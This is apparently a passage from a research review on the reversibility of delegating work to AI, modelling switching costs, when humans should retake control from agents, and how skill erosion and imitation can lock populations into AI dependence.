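Moderate progress makes deployment worthwhile. Rapid progress makes deployment even more valuable, but it raises the value of the pilot faster, because a firm that has built up its skills can use them on the much better system that arrives later. Greater uncertainty about progress also raises the value of piloting and waiting, since the firm can decline to deploy if AI improves less than expected, but it doesn't change the value of immediate deployment.

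That last result depends on the model not allowing firms to return. A firm that regrets deploying cannot reverse the decision, so good and bad surprises cancel. If it could return at a cost R, it would have some protection against bad surprises, and uncertainty would raise the value of deploying too. Tewari's firms would also need a reason to return, which they lack because the yearly surplus from a deployed system is never negative. The model is therefore informative about K and timing but almost uninformative about R. Tewari also treats modularity as free, though in practice it can make a system slower and more expensive.

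The insurer's adjusters stay in their jobs during a pilot, so ending it costs very little. Tewari does not count this advantage. A pilot is the only use of AI in this model that keeps R close to zero.

### Handing control back during a project

The same reasoning applies on a much shorter timescale when a person supervises an AI agent and could take over at any point. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this case. At each moment, either the agent works alone or a person directs the work with AI assistance. Human direction is more reliable but more expensive, and every handover incurs the same fee in either direction, so K and R are equal.

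The model's main addition is that one error makes others more likely. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, which then misleads it further. Yan and colleagues looked for this pattern in records of real agents. In 78 coding sessions set aside for testing, which contained 52 incidents, predictions were better when they used the history of earlier incidents. The same was true in a second set of 950 task runs. They describe these analyses as exploratory, and the error labels for the coding sessions were provisional.

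They then trained a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulated project. The policy sets how hard the person should check the AI's work and how likely a handover of control is in the next short interval. It can't replace an emergency stop, because it doesn't set the exact moment of a handover. It scored better than keeping either the agent or a person in charge throughout.

When the fixed part of the cost of human work rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline, the share of time under human control fell from 76% to 14% in projects that began with the agent in charge, and from almost 100% to 19% in projects that began with a person. Bursts of errors also became more common. In the terms used above, cheaper human labour lowers z, AI's advantage, but does not change the return threshold, so z falls to the threshold sooner and people take over earlier.

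Doubling the switching fee reduced the average number of handovers from 1.46 to 0.91 in projects that started with the agent, and from 2.01 to 0.66 in those that started with a person. The share of human time fell slightly in the first group, from 46% to 43%, but rose from 58% to 83% in the second. The gap between the groups, which differed only in who began the work, therefore grew from 12 percentage points to about 40. A higher switching cost favours whoever is already doing the job, whether AI or a person, and this dependence on the starting point is called hysteresis.

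Halving the fee had hardly any effect. Handovers became slightly rarer, although the theory predicts they should become more common. The drop is probably noise from training, because Yan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each setting and their error margins leave out variation between training runs. They also assume that the simulated person is always available and never gets out of practice, which is reasonable for a project lasting a few days but not for an insurer that dismissed its adjusters three years ago.

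### Real managers do not solve these equations

Claims directors do not choose when to automate by equating the slopes of two value functions, so it is fair to question whether a model that assumes they do can describe firms' decisions or help improve them.

The model remains useful as advice despite the objection, because approximate answers are nearly as good as exact ones. For a firm whose people still do the task, with AI no better or worse than they are and k = 0.1, the best threshold is 0.184, which makes the option to change worth about 6.1 times the annual human cost. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 still gives the firm more than 98% of that value. A manager can achieve this with a crude payback rule, changing only when the change would pay for itself within a fixed period, which can be anywhere from four months to a year.

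The simple break-even rule does far worse. A firm that switches whenever z passes 0.005 in either direction gets none of the value, because switching costs cancel out the gains. It would have an even chance of reversing each decision within about two days. No real firm would switch that often, which suggests that managers already leave some margin, even if they couldn't explain why.

It is less certain that the model describes how firms behave. Firms do wait well past break-even and stay in business through long losses, as Dixit observed, and the model predicts both. But inertia, or a director who refuses to admit a mistake, would produce the same behaviour. The explanations differ when costs become more volatile, because a firm that follows the model will then wait longer, whereas a stubborn director will not react. A modeller who wants to predict when firms will return, rather than advise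 them, should therefore try a range of thresholds and check whether the conclusion holds.

A more serious difficulty is that managers may not know z. Before delegating, the insurer can compare the AI system with its adjusters on the same claims. Three years later it has nobody to compare the system with and can only guess how well people would perform. *A Brownian optimal switching problem under incomplete information* (Olofsson, 2015) analyses almost the same problem as the derivation above, with a random payoff in one position, zero in the other and fixed switching costs. But it covers a limited period, and the manager sees only noisy signals of the payoff. The manager can still make the best decision available by using an up-to-date estimate of the payoff in place of its true value. More noise never makes the manager better off, and as the noise fades, the value of the position approaches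 what it would be with full information. An insurer that stops measuring how well people would perform therefore loses part of the value of its option to return, even if R has not risen.

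## Making the cost of return grow with time

The day after the insurer dismisses its adjusters, it could probably rehire most of them by phone. Five years later, some have retired, others have found better jobs, and the policies they knew have changed. In a model with a single value of R, the cost of return is the same on both dates. Models usually assume fixed costs. For example, *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) lets the cost of switching depend on the direction but not on the date. The theory does not require this assumption. *Finite-horizon optimal multiple switching with signed switching costs* (Martyr, 2014) gives conditions under which an optimal strategy exists even when the costs vary randomly over time. For delegation to AI, the natural choice is to let R depend on t, the number of years since people last did the task.

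### What grows and what levels off

According to *AI Debris* (2026), organisations that remove an AI system may find that they lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in human decisions, although they often believe that their old capabilities will come back by themselves.

People lose skill when they stop practising, and a meta-analysis cited in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) puts the loss at about 1.4 standard deviations after a year. But retraining an adjuster should never cost more than training a beginner, so this part of R levels off. The scale in *Our requirements if you are returning to practice*, from Britain's Health and Care Professions Council, has the same shape. It requires no updating for absences of under two years, 30 days for two to five years, and 60 days for anything longer. These are regulatory minimums and don't measure lost skill. *An Empirical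 Model of Sunk Costs and the Decision to Export* (Roberts and Tybout, 1993) measured something similar for plants that had stopped exporting. After a year away, a plant could start again for much less than a first-time exporter would pay. After a longer absence, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The upper limit on the cost of return can be high if little is left to learn from. In the model from *The enrichment paradox* (2026), recovery takes 28.0 units of time when people keep a fair capacity to relearn, and 77.8 when an institution has lost almost all of that capacity.

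Staff departures also stop adding to R once nobody is left, but they can do a lot of damage before then. The remaining adjusters have to cover the work until the new ones are ready, and their own skills may be declining. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give an example in which capability falls by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that needs a capability of 1 throughout must then start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. If it starts with exactly 1, it falls short in the second period, however good its training plan is.

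Records can go out of date or disappear. The US National Nuclear Security Administration needed to restart production of Fogbank, a warhead material it had last made in the 1980s, but recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put the resulting cost overrun at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. The new plant's late opening and the agency's failure to use its pilot plant as planned also contributed. In answers reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency denied having lost the knowledge but accepted that retirements had made the job harder.

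The cost of catching up on changes in procedure probably levels off too. Adjusters who come back after ten years have to learn the current rules, but they can skip the versions in between. Business growth, however, can keep raising the cost of return without levelling off. If AI lets the insurer handle three times as many claims, returning to manual work requires a team three times the size of the old one. *When Not to Automate* (2026) describes the costs of reversal as compounding while manual fallbacks deteriorate. But its warning signal depends on the share of working time automated (80% or more, with no step that a regulator reserves for people), so it would be the same after one year as after ten.

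### Three shapes for R(t)

Suppose the insurer's remaining know-how shrinks at a constant rate d, so that a fraction e^(−dt) is left after t years, and that the insurer has to pay to rebuild the rest. Then

R(t) = R₀ + R₁(1 − e^(−dt))

R₀ is the cost of returning immediately, and R₁ is the most that delay can add to it. For the insurer, whose claims team costs $10 million a year, the illustrative values are R₀ = $1 million, R₁ = $7 million and d = 0.25. These values span the range of R in the earlier tables.

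R could also grow linearly, by $1 million each year. Or it could stay at $1 million until the last trained adjuster leaves after four years, then jump to $8 million and remain there.

| Years since delegation | R levels off | R grows linearly | R jumps after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.5m | $2.0m | $1.0m |
| 5 | $6.0m | $6.0m | $8.0m |
| 10 | $7.4m | $11.0m | $8.0m |

Now suppose AI costs the insurer more than adjusters would, by a known amount every year for ever. At a discount rate of 5%, a return is worth twenty times that annual loss. Call this value V. If R levels off, a return stops being worthwhile after

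T = (1/d) ln[R₁/(R₀ + R₁ − V)]

years, provided V lies between R₀ and R₀ + R₁. A loss of $300,000 a year, for example, makes V $6 million, and T is (1/0.25) ln(7/2), or 5.0 years.

| Annual loss from keeping AI | Deadline if R levels off | Deadline if R grows linearly | Deadline if R jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 7 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| $200,000 | 2.2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| $300,000 | 5.0 years | 5 years | 4 years |
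| $500,000 | none | 9 years | none |

The last row matters most for arguments about permanence. Under linear growth, R eventually exceeds what a return would save, however large the annual loss, so any delegation becomes irreversible if people leave it long enough. But if R levels off at $8 million, a loss of more than $400,000 a year justifies a return at any date. To get Kulveit and colleagues' "effectively irreversible" from the passage of time alone, a modeller therefore needs an R that grows without limit, or one that levels off too high for any loss from AI to justify a return.

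The jump is the hardest shape to manage because nothing seems wrong beforehand. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm whose use of AI leaves junior staff with too little practice to become senior. In the baseline, the firm loses no output until 2032, when the number of senior staff falls below the number it needs. The loss then reaches 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These are model results, not data, but a firm like this could watch its output closely for years without learning anything about R.

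### Returning before the evidence is in

Uncertainty normally favours waiting, as the previous section showed, but a rising R is a reason to return sooner. If the insurer expects to return eventually, postponing the return briefly costs the current loss plus the increase in R, and saves the interest on R. One year after delegation, R is rising by $1.36 million a year, while the interest is only $0.13 million a year.

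Suppose at this point AI costs the insurer $400,000 a year more than adjusters would. The supplier promises to fix the fault within two years, and the board thinks this has an even chance of working. If the fix works, AI and adjusters will cost the same. If it fails, the extra cost will continue forever. The board can return the work to adjusters now or wait two years to see whether the fix works. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, discounted to the present.

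| | Return now | Wait two years, then return if the fix has failed |
|---|---|---|
| R stays at its year-one level | $2.55m | $1.91m |
| R keeps growing, to $4.69m in year three | $2.55m | $2.88m |

The board should wait if R is constant but return at once if R grows, even though there is a 50% chance that the return will prove unnecessary. The board also needs less evidence to act when R grows, because an immediate return is the better choice once the chance that the fault is permanent exceeds 42%, compared with 78% when R is constant.

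The result is fairly sensitive to the repaired system's savings. If it would save the insurer more than about $37,000 a year compared with adjusters, waiting becomes the better choice again. The insurer may also have a third option, which is to stop R from growing while the evidence comes in. Holding R at its year-one level for those two years would be worth up to about $630,000 to the insurer, which could pay for a few adjusters to keep handling claims.

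The reason to hurry also disappears after about six and a half years, because R is then rising by less than the interest on it. An insurer that has waited that long may as well wait for better evidence.

### When reliance and skill affect each other

The formula for R(t) takes the extent of delegation as given. But people may delegate more because their skills have faded, which makes their skills fade further. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this feedback for one person who does many similar tasks and hands some to AI.

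The person's skill θ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, and p is the share of tasks they delegate. The AI system has a fixed skill θₐ. The expected loss on a piece of work is the square of the distance from perfect skill, so it is (1 − θ)² for the person and (1 − θₐ)² for AI. Skill and delegation then change as follows:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

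In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning from the tasks the person still does, which slows as they approach perfection. Δpθ represents forgetting, which increases with the share delegated. In the second equation, the person delegates more when AI's expected loss is smaller than their own and less when it is larger. The constant κ sets how quickly they adjust. The factors outside the brackets keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

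If somebody fixes p, only the first equation matters. Its bracket is positive when skill is very low and falls steadily as skill rises, so it crosses zero once, at

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

Skill settles there from any starting point above zero, so past delegation has no lasting effect, and cutting p brings the skill back. With Δ = 2, a person who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up at 0.54, and one who always delegates half ends up at 0.33.

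When p responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. The person either reaches full skill and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses all skill. Between these outcomes is a saddle, a balance point that attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others. At the saddle, the person is as good as AI and learning offsets forgetting, so θ = θₐ and p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

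Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single boundary curve runs through the saddle, never slopes downwards as skill rises, and splits all starting points into two regions. People who start above the curve, delegating too much for their level of skill, lose the skill entirely, while those who start below it keep learning. The model is therefore bistable, and beginners are the most exposed to losing the skill because the boundary is lowest for them.

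### What happens to the default learner

With the default values (θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2), the saddle is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of one third. The default learner starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. The boundary at that skill is about 24%, so the learner starts above it, on the wrong side. Solving the equations numerically gives the following path.

| Time | Skill | Share delegated | Expected loss | Expected loss had the learner never used AI |
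|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 99% | 0.25 | 0.01 |

AI improves the learner's work at first, but by time 0.26 the learner would be doing better had they never used it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that such a reversal always happens if the learner starts out worse than AI. In this example, an early skill test would not have given a warning, because the learner's skill rises until about time 1.7 before falling. The work also never gets worse than it was at the beginning, so someone would have to compare the learner with people who never used AI to notice the problem.

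A second learner with the same skill who delegates 20% of tasks starts below the boundary and ends up with full skill. But if AI's skill rises to 0.8, the saddle moves to a delegated share of 11%. The boundary never slopes downwards, so it is at most 11% for anyone with a skill below 0.8, and the second learner now loses the skill too. This illustrates the theorem that better AI enlarges the low-skill region. By the same theorem, anyone who delegates at all and has less than perfect skill is on the boundary at some level of AI skill short of perfection, and above it at any higher level.

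Better AI also makes the outcome less harmful, as the model measures harm. A person who delegates everything gets work of AI's quality, so the final loss is 0.25 when θₐ is 0.5 and 0.04 when it is 0.8. The long-run loss exists only because the model assumes that enough practice makes a person better than AI. If that is false, a person who delegates still loses their independence, but the quality of their work does not fall.

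### The reversal cost inside the model

These equations include no fee for returning, but they imply that returning takes time. Suppose a person with a skill of 0.5 delegates everything for a while, then loses access to the AI system. After one unit of time with AI, they need 1.3 units of practice to get back to 0.5. After ten units they need 3.8, and after a hundred, 6.3. Each tenfold increase in time with AI adds roughly 2.5 units of practice. This is a fourth shape for R(t), which keeps rising but ever more slowly. R(t) has no ceiling because skill can fall to zero. It would level off if people always kept some basic skill, as they do in the general version of the model.

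In this model, taking AI away always restores skill eventually, because practice rebuilds any skill above zero. In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026), however, the low-capacity state stays stable after people lose access to AI, so they also need help to rebuild. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) finds that the switching cost depends on history when people also imitate one another.

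### Interventions that move the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi study three ways to bring more people into the region where they keep learning.

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty λ to every delegated task, so that the person deciding how much to delegate treats AI's expected loss as (1 − θₐ)² + λ. The penalty could be a rule that makes delegation slightly inconvenient, or a training goal that rewards practice. It affects delegation in the same way as a less capable AI system would, by moving the boundary up. For the default learner, a λ of about 0.04 is enough at the start, when AI's own expected loss is 0.25. By time 5, when the learner delegates 65% of tasks, the required λ is roughly 0.27, about seven times as large.

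A teacher or employer can also penalise AI-generated work that they detect, so that it incurs a loss of 1 − θₐ instead of (1 − θₐ)². With the default values, this is equivalent to setting λ to a quarter of the detection rate, so detecting one piece in five would keep the default learner on the right side of the boundary.

The third intervention makes people more cautious, so they cut their reliance faster when AI does worse than they do. It enlarges the high-skill region, but only for people who are already better than AI. The default learner's skill never exceeds 0.43, so AI never does worse than the learner and the extra caution never takes effect. A policy of telling staff to stop using AI when they can outperform it likewise fails to protect the trainees who most need protection.

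### What the model leaves out

Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate the model to data, and they present it as a guide to possible patterns. A unit of time could be a month or a decade, so the table above does not give a deadline for any real firm. They explain how to estimate the parameters from records of repeated tasks, but they demonstrate the method only on invented numbers. The method would also need people to do some randomly chosen tasks without AI, because someone who chooses what to delegate may keep only the easy work and look more skilled than they are.

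The two stable outcomes remain under several changes to the assumptions, including noisy feedback and AI that improves over time. People may also learn by studying AI's output. If this learning is half as strong as forgetting, a person who delegates everything settles at a skill of 0.17 instead of zero. A firm can also regain skill by hiring people who kept practising elsewhere, if there are any.

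The learner also compares only today's results with and without AI, and ignores what delegation will do to their skill. The firm in the previous section would count that future loss, so it might keep its staff in practice when the learner would not. But foresight may help less than one would hope. The organisation in Gan and Gan's model anticipates the loss of skill and bears all the harm from errors, yet in their simulation it still lets its reserve run down when its automated checker improves. With the best of three checkers, it detects 99.3% of errors, against 86.8% with the worst. But when the checker first fails, staff who had the best one detect only 21.5% of errors by themselves, against 75.0% for staff who had the worst. The better checker still lowers the organisation's expected costs, so by that measure letting the reserve run down is not a mistake.

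## Modelling a population that loses and relearns skills

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner decides how much to delegate by comparing their own work with AI's. People also copy each other, which can keep them from going back to unaided work. If everyone in an office has relied on AI for years, nobody there can show the others what good unaided work is worth. In November 2026, Lambiotte built a population model of this problem that is simple enough to work through in full.

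### How Lambiotte's model works

The model has 10,000 self-employed claims adjusters, each free to work with or without AI. Each has a skill s between 0 and 1, which is the quality of the work they could do unaided. An adjuster working without AI earns s, so a full expert earns 1. An adjuster using AI earns b − cx regardless of skill, where b is the benefit of AI-assisted work and x is the share of adjusters who use AI. The constant c measures crowding, the fall in the value of AI-assisted work as more people produce it. Crowding is zero to begin with, so b = 0.6 means that AI-assisted work is worth 60% as much as an expert's unaided work.

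Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI:

ds/dt = g(1 − s) while working without AI

ds/dt = −fs while using AI

Here g is the speed of relearning and f is the speed of erosion, both 0.2 by default. The unit of time is the average interval at which people reconsider how they work. Lambiotte suggests treating it as a week for illustration, so that skills adapt over about five weeks. Many professional skills probably adapt far more slowly.

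When adjusters reconsider, each looks at one randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the adjuster copies them with probability

½ + ½β(colleague's earnings − own earnings)

where β, set at 0.8, is how much earnings matter. An AI user earning 0.6 who happens to look at an expert will copy them 66% of the time. But the AI user does not acquire the expert's skill by doing so. They earn whatever their own remaining skill is worth, which may be nothing.

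### When AI spreads and when people go back

Suppose all the adjusters are experts and one of them takes up AI. That adjuster earns b while the others earn 1, so AI spreads only if b is above 1. This adoption threshold does not depend on how fast people learn or forget.

Now suppose everyone has used AI for so long that their skills have gone, and one adjuster stops using it. Lambiotte calls this person a holdout. The holdout earns nothing at first, and after t weeks earns 1 − e^(−gt). All the while they keep reconsidering and may go back to AI. Anyone they win over also starts with no skill. Working without AI therefore spreads only if each holdout converts, on average, more than one AI user before switching back. If s̄ is the holdout's average skill over that period, the number of converts is

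[1 + β(s̄ − b)] / [1 + β(b − s̄)]

which is above 1 exactly when s̄ is above b. The population returns only if a lone holdout regains enough skill before giving up.

With the default values, the return threshold is b = 0.32. At b = 0.6, the average holdout has a skill of 0.26 and converts 0.57 people, so the movement dies out. At b = 0.2, each holdout converts about 1.3 people, so the movement grows. Lambiotte also simulated 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users with no skill. Their chance of bringing AI use below half fell to zero between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34, as the formula predicts.

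The threshold has a simple form under weak selection, meaning that earnings hardly affect whom people copy. A holdout then switches back at a rate of ½ a week, whatever their skill, so their average skill is

s̄ = ∫ ½e^(−t/2) (1 − e^(−gt)) dt = g/(g + ½) = ρ/(1 + ρ)

where ρ = 2g compares the speed of skill change with the speed of behaviour change (it has nothing to do with Tewari's ρ). The default ρ of 0.4 gives 0.29. The threshold is slightly higher when earnings matter more, because the least skilled holdouts are then the first to give up.

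For any b between 0.32 and 1, the population is bistable. Experts stay experts, and AI users stay AI users even if their work is worth only a third of what experts would produce. Without skill erosion both thresholds would be 1, so erosion creates the whole gap, and only by making it harder for AI users to become experts again.

### How much of this is a reversal cost

The reversal cost in this model is the work an adjuster loses while retraining. For an expert who has used AI for t weeks, it is (1 − e^(−ft))/g weeks of expert work. With the default values, this levels off at five weeks, so R(t) has the first of the three shapes described in the previous section.

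Five weeks' work is little to give up for a permanent gain. An adjuster with no skill left who planned ahead, discounting future earnings at a rate r, would return for good whenever b was below g/(g + r). At a discount rate of 5% a year, this threshold is 0.995. The formula for imitators under weak selection is the same with ½ in place of r, so they behave like people who discount the future at 50% a week. Skill loss makes going back unattractive at first, but short-sighted copying accounts for most of the gap between the thresholds. The discount rate would matter more if skills were slower to rebuild. With g at 0.2 a year instead of 0.2 a week, someone who planned ahead would return only if b was below 0.8.

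Short-sightedness also explains why the adoption threshold stays at 1. Unlike the forward-looking firm in the investment model, Lambiotte's adjusters ignore R when they adopt AI, so the difficulty of returning does not deter them.

### Relearning and erosion do different jobs

Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, but changing the speed of erosion has no effect on it. Once everyone has relied on AI for long enough, their skills are gone however quickly they eroded, so a holdout starts from zero. In the simulations, holdouts were as likely to succeed when skills had eroded at a rate of 0.4 as at 0.1.

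Retraining schemes for people who give up AI, or measures that give holdouts longer to improve, such as a commitment to work without AI for a minimum period, could therefore make a return possible where it was not. AI tools that keep their users engaged would slow the loss of skill but would not change the return threshold.

Slower erosion makes a population harder to tip into dependence. An unstable balance lies between the two stable states, and a population whose skills have adjusted to how people work will move away from it towards one of them. At b = 0.6, the balance is at 71% of people using AI when f is 0.1, 59% when f is 0.2, and 48% when f is 0.4. When erosion is faster, people who come back from AI have lost more of their skill while using it, which makes the remaining non-users less skilled as a group and so less attractive to copy.

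### Equal averages, opposite outcomes

In this model, a regulator who tracks only the obvious measures, the share of people using AI and average skill, cannot tell where a population is heading. For example, two populations with b = 0.6 might each have 700 AI users and 600 experts per 1,000 people, with the non-experts having no skill.

| | Experts among the 300 non-users | Experts among the 700 AI users | Outcome |
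|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 270 | 330 | Everyone returns to unaided work |
| Population B | 120 | 480 | Everyone ends up using AI |

The boundary that Lambiotte fitted to the simulations is at about 200 experts among the 300 non-users. Experts who work without AI show their colleagues what skill can earn, but those who use AI earn the same as any other user, so nobody can see their skill, and it erodes until they switch back. An expert among the non-users influences the outcome about three times as much as an expert among the AI users.

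For populations that start with 70% of people using AI, a rule based only on initial average skill predicted 86% of the simulated outcomes. Equations that track the mean and spread of skill among users and non-users separately predicted 97%. Spread matters because the least skilled non-users are the most likely to take up AI, which raises the average skill of the remaining non-users.

### How long a temporary advantage must last

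If everyone in a population uses AI, there is nobody working without it to copy, so the population could never return to working without AI, even if AI became worthless. Lambiotte avoids this by adding exploration, in which people pick a way of working at random 2% of the times they reconsider. This narrows the bistable range from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82, because a few people are always working the other way.

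Lambiotte then started a population at b = 0.6 with hardly anyone using AI, temporarily raised b to 1.2, and returned it to 0.6. A period of low prices might have the same effect on b. When the boost lasted 15 weeks, all 20 simulated populations went back to unaided work. When it lasted 16 weeks, 30% of them stayed with AI, and at 17 weeks all of them did. In the model, an introductory offer of about four months was enough to keep people using AI after it ended, although AI was no better than before the offer.

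The critical time falls from 37 weeks to 11 as the speed of erosion rises from 0.05 to 0.8. It seems to approach a minimum of about nine weeks, probably because AI use takes time to spread from the first few users no matter how fast skills erode. There are fewer of these early users when there is less exploration, and with exploration at 0.5% the critical time is about 24 weeks.

"Stayed with AI" here means for all 400 simulated weeks, or nearly eight years. With exploration, random fluctuations would eventually move a finite population out of either state, so neither is absorbing. But this may take too long to help the people affected.

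The speed at which b changes also affects when people switch. When b rose and fell over about two years each way, half the population had adopted AI by the time b reached 1.11, but b had to fall to 0.19 before half had returned. When b changed more than thirty times more slowly, these values were 0.86 and 0.45. Someone observing a rapid change would overestimate how far AI's benefit has to fall before people go back, because part of the gap between the two values is only delay.

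### Crowding can remove the hysteresis

So far, the value of AI-assisted work has not depended on how many people produce it. With crowding, it earns b − c when everyone uses AI, so the return threshold rises to c + 0.32. A crowding cost of 0.3 would be enough to return a population at b = 0.6 to working without AI, because its AI-assisted work would be worth only 0.3. The adoption threshold stays at 1, since a lone AI user causes no crowding. If c is above 0.68, the return threshold exceeds the adoption threshold and the hysteresis disappears. Users and non-users then coexist in proportions that depend on b, not on history. Removing the hysteresis takes less crowding when people keep their choices for longer; at ρ = 2.1, a c of 0.3 is sufficient.

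Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, had reached similar results a month earlier with a closely related model. They derive crowding from the overlap between people's outputs. If AI-assisted work clusters in a few types while unaided work is spread evenly, each new AI user makes other AI users' work less distinctive. This argument fits illustrators, advertising writers and researchers racing to publish first. It hardly applies to claims adjusters, because a correct decision on a burst pipe is just as valuable when many other adjusters have made similar ones. Crowding is therefore an unreliable safeguard, and it is strongest in occupations where originality is valued.

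More varied AI output also reduces crowding, which removes one of the reasons to go back to working without AI. In an example with ρ = 1, Frigerio and colleagues cut the clustering of AI output by more than half. The point at which people take up AI barely moved, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the point at which they return fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They do not conclude that AI output should be uniform. The calculation holds the value of AI-assisted work fixed, and variety might well increase that value.

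Frigerio and colleagues also show that hysteresis depends heavily on whether each person has their own skill. If everyone has the population's average skill, their equations predict hysteresis for any b between 0.33 and 0.92. When individuals differ and ρ is about 1, the range shrinks to 0.79–0.96, less than a third as wide. People who work without AI are more skilled than average, which partly protects them from the general decline and keeps unaided work worth copying. A model that uses one average skill for everyone therefore tends to exaggerate lock-in.

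The same persistence that weakens lock-in also makes skill more unequal. Suppose 40% of a population uses AI and average skill is 0.6. When ρ is 0.03, people change their way of working so often that most have a skill within 0.1 of the average. When ρ is 3, Frigerio and colleagues' formula puts 27% of people below 0.1 and 46% above 0.9. The second population is also more likely to return to unaided work. AI tools that preserve some skill would reduce both lock-in and inequality. With ρ = 1 and c = 0.25, hysteresis disappears if people who rely on AI keep at least 47% of full skill.

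Both models make strong simplifications. They let anyone meet anyone, give everyone the same job and leave out wages, and neither is fitted to data on people adopting or giving up AI. The assumption that a user's skill adds nothing to AI-assisted work also matters. In a version with some crowding and exploration, Lambiotte lets AI users earn an extra 40% of their own skill, and the bistable range shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05. Lock-in is therefore mainly a danger with AI that replaces expertise, and much less with AI that experts use better than beginners do.

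### The enrichment paradox and its threshold

*The enrichment paradox* is much more pessimistic about returning. Its title borrows from ecology, where enriching the food supply of a prey species can destabilise the whole system. Here the enrichment is better AI. With the symbols changed to match those above, its equation for skill is

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − x) − βsx

where x is the share of tasks delegated, α the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting, and ε a small allowance for learning from nothing, usually 0.01. People delegate more when AI is more capable than they are, and when others delegate more.

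In simulations of 100 people, average skill stays above 0.8 while AI's capability is below 0.80. Average skill falls to 0.59 when capability reaches 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. The drop is steepest near 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. Varying the other parameters moves this threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92.

In the underlying equations, full skill and full dependence are both stable for any AI capability below 1, so the starting point decides which one people reach. The simulated people all start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. The capability threshold for collapse would presumably be lower if they started with less skill or delegated more. The paper treats the threshold as a hypothesis. It also estimates AI's capability by dividing benchmark scores by those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and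 GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. By that measure AI passed the threshold years ago, though the paper notes that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real work.

The calibration is better evidence for the speed of forgetting than for the threshold. For each of four fields (school mathematics, endoscopy, navigation and flying), the paper sets β to match a single reported decline, such as a 21% fall in how often endoscopists found growths after 12 weeks of working with AI. One free parameter can be set to match one number whatever the equation, so these matches do not test the equation. For flying, the paper also treats a 38% failure rate among pilots on a test as a 38% loss of skill.

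A more demanding test uses PISA, the OECD's international school tests. With three parameters, the model accounts for 95% of the variation in 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But internet use is a proxy for delegation here, and no one in these countries took the technology away, so we cannot tell from the data whether skills would have come back.

The paper's best-known recommendation is that people do 20% of their tasks without AI. At an AI capability of 0.9, this raises long-run skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which is the basis for the paper's claim of 92% more capability. People would still have lost more than two thirds of full skill. Reaching the paper's resilience level of 0.5 takes about 40% unaided practice, which gives 0.528. AI breakdowns also raise long-run skill, which settles at 0.346 if AI fails a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 if it never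 fails.

People might instead use the time they save to get better at something else. The paper tests this with two skills and finds a modest benefit, but only while AI is good at one and poor at the other.

### Why the skill equation decides whether people can return

In Lambiotte's model, practice adds skill at any level, and most when skill is lowest. In *The enrichment paradox*, growth is roughly proportional to the skill people already have. If ε is zero, someone with no skill learns nothing however long they practise, so zero skill is an absorbing state by construction. Huang and Vishnoi's equation has the same property, and they describe the factor responsible as a modelling choice, not an empirical claim.

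The table shows how long people need to regain half of full skill after giving up AI completely. The learning rate is 0.05 in every column.

| Skill when AI is removed | Practice adds skill from any level | Growth proportional to skill | The same, with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 44 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 92 | 78 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 138 | 90 |
| 0 | 14 | never | 92 |

For people who have lost all their skill, recovery either takes 14 units of time or never happens, depending on the equation. With even a tiny ε, the equation that gave no recovery gives 92 units, because growth speeds up once it has begun. The supplement to *The enrichment paradox* gives about 2,000 units for the case with a tiny ε, which does not follow from its equation. Its warning that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation appears to depend on the same error.

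The value of compulsory practice also depends on how skill grows. Suppose people always delegate 80% of their tasks, and that they learn and forget at the same speed. If practice adds skill from any level, their skill settles at 0.2, as it does under the equation in Catrinescu's model. If growth is instead proportional to skill and ε is zero, they end up with no skill. In that case, a 20% practice rule preserves some skill only if people forget less than a quarter as fast as they learn. Otherwise, it only slows the loss.

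Adding proportional growth to Lambiotte's model greatly affects holdouts, who start from zero and rarely persist for more than a few weeks. With ε at 0.01, the return threshold under weak selection falls from 0.29 to about 0.007, so AI would have to be almost worthless before people gave it up. The adoption threshold is still 1, and the speed of erosion still doesn't affect whether a population that has lost all its skill can return.

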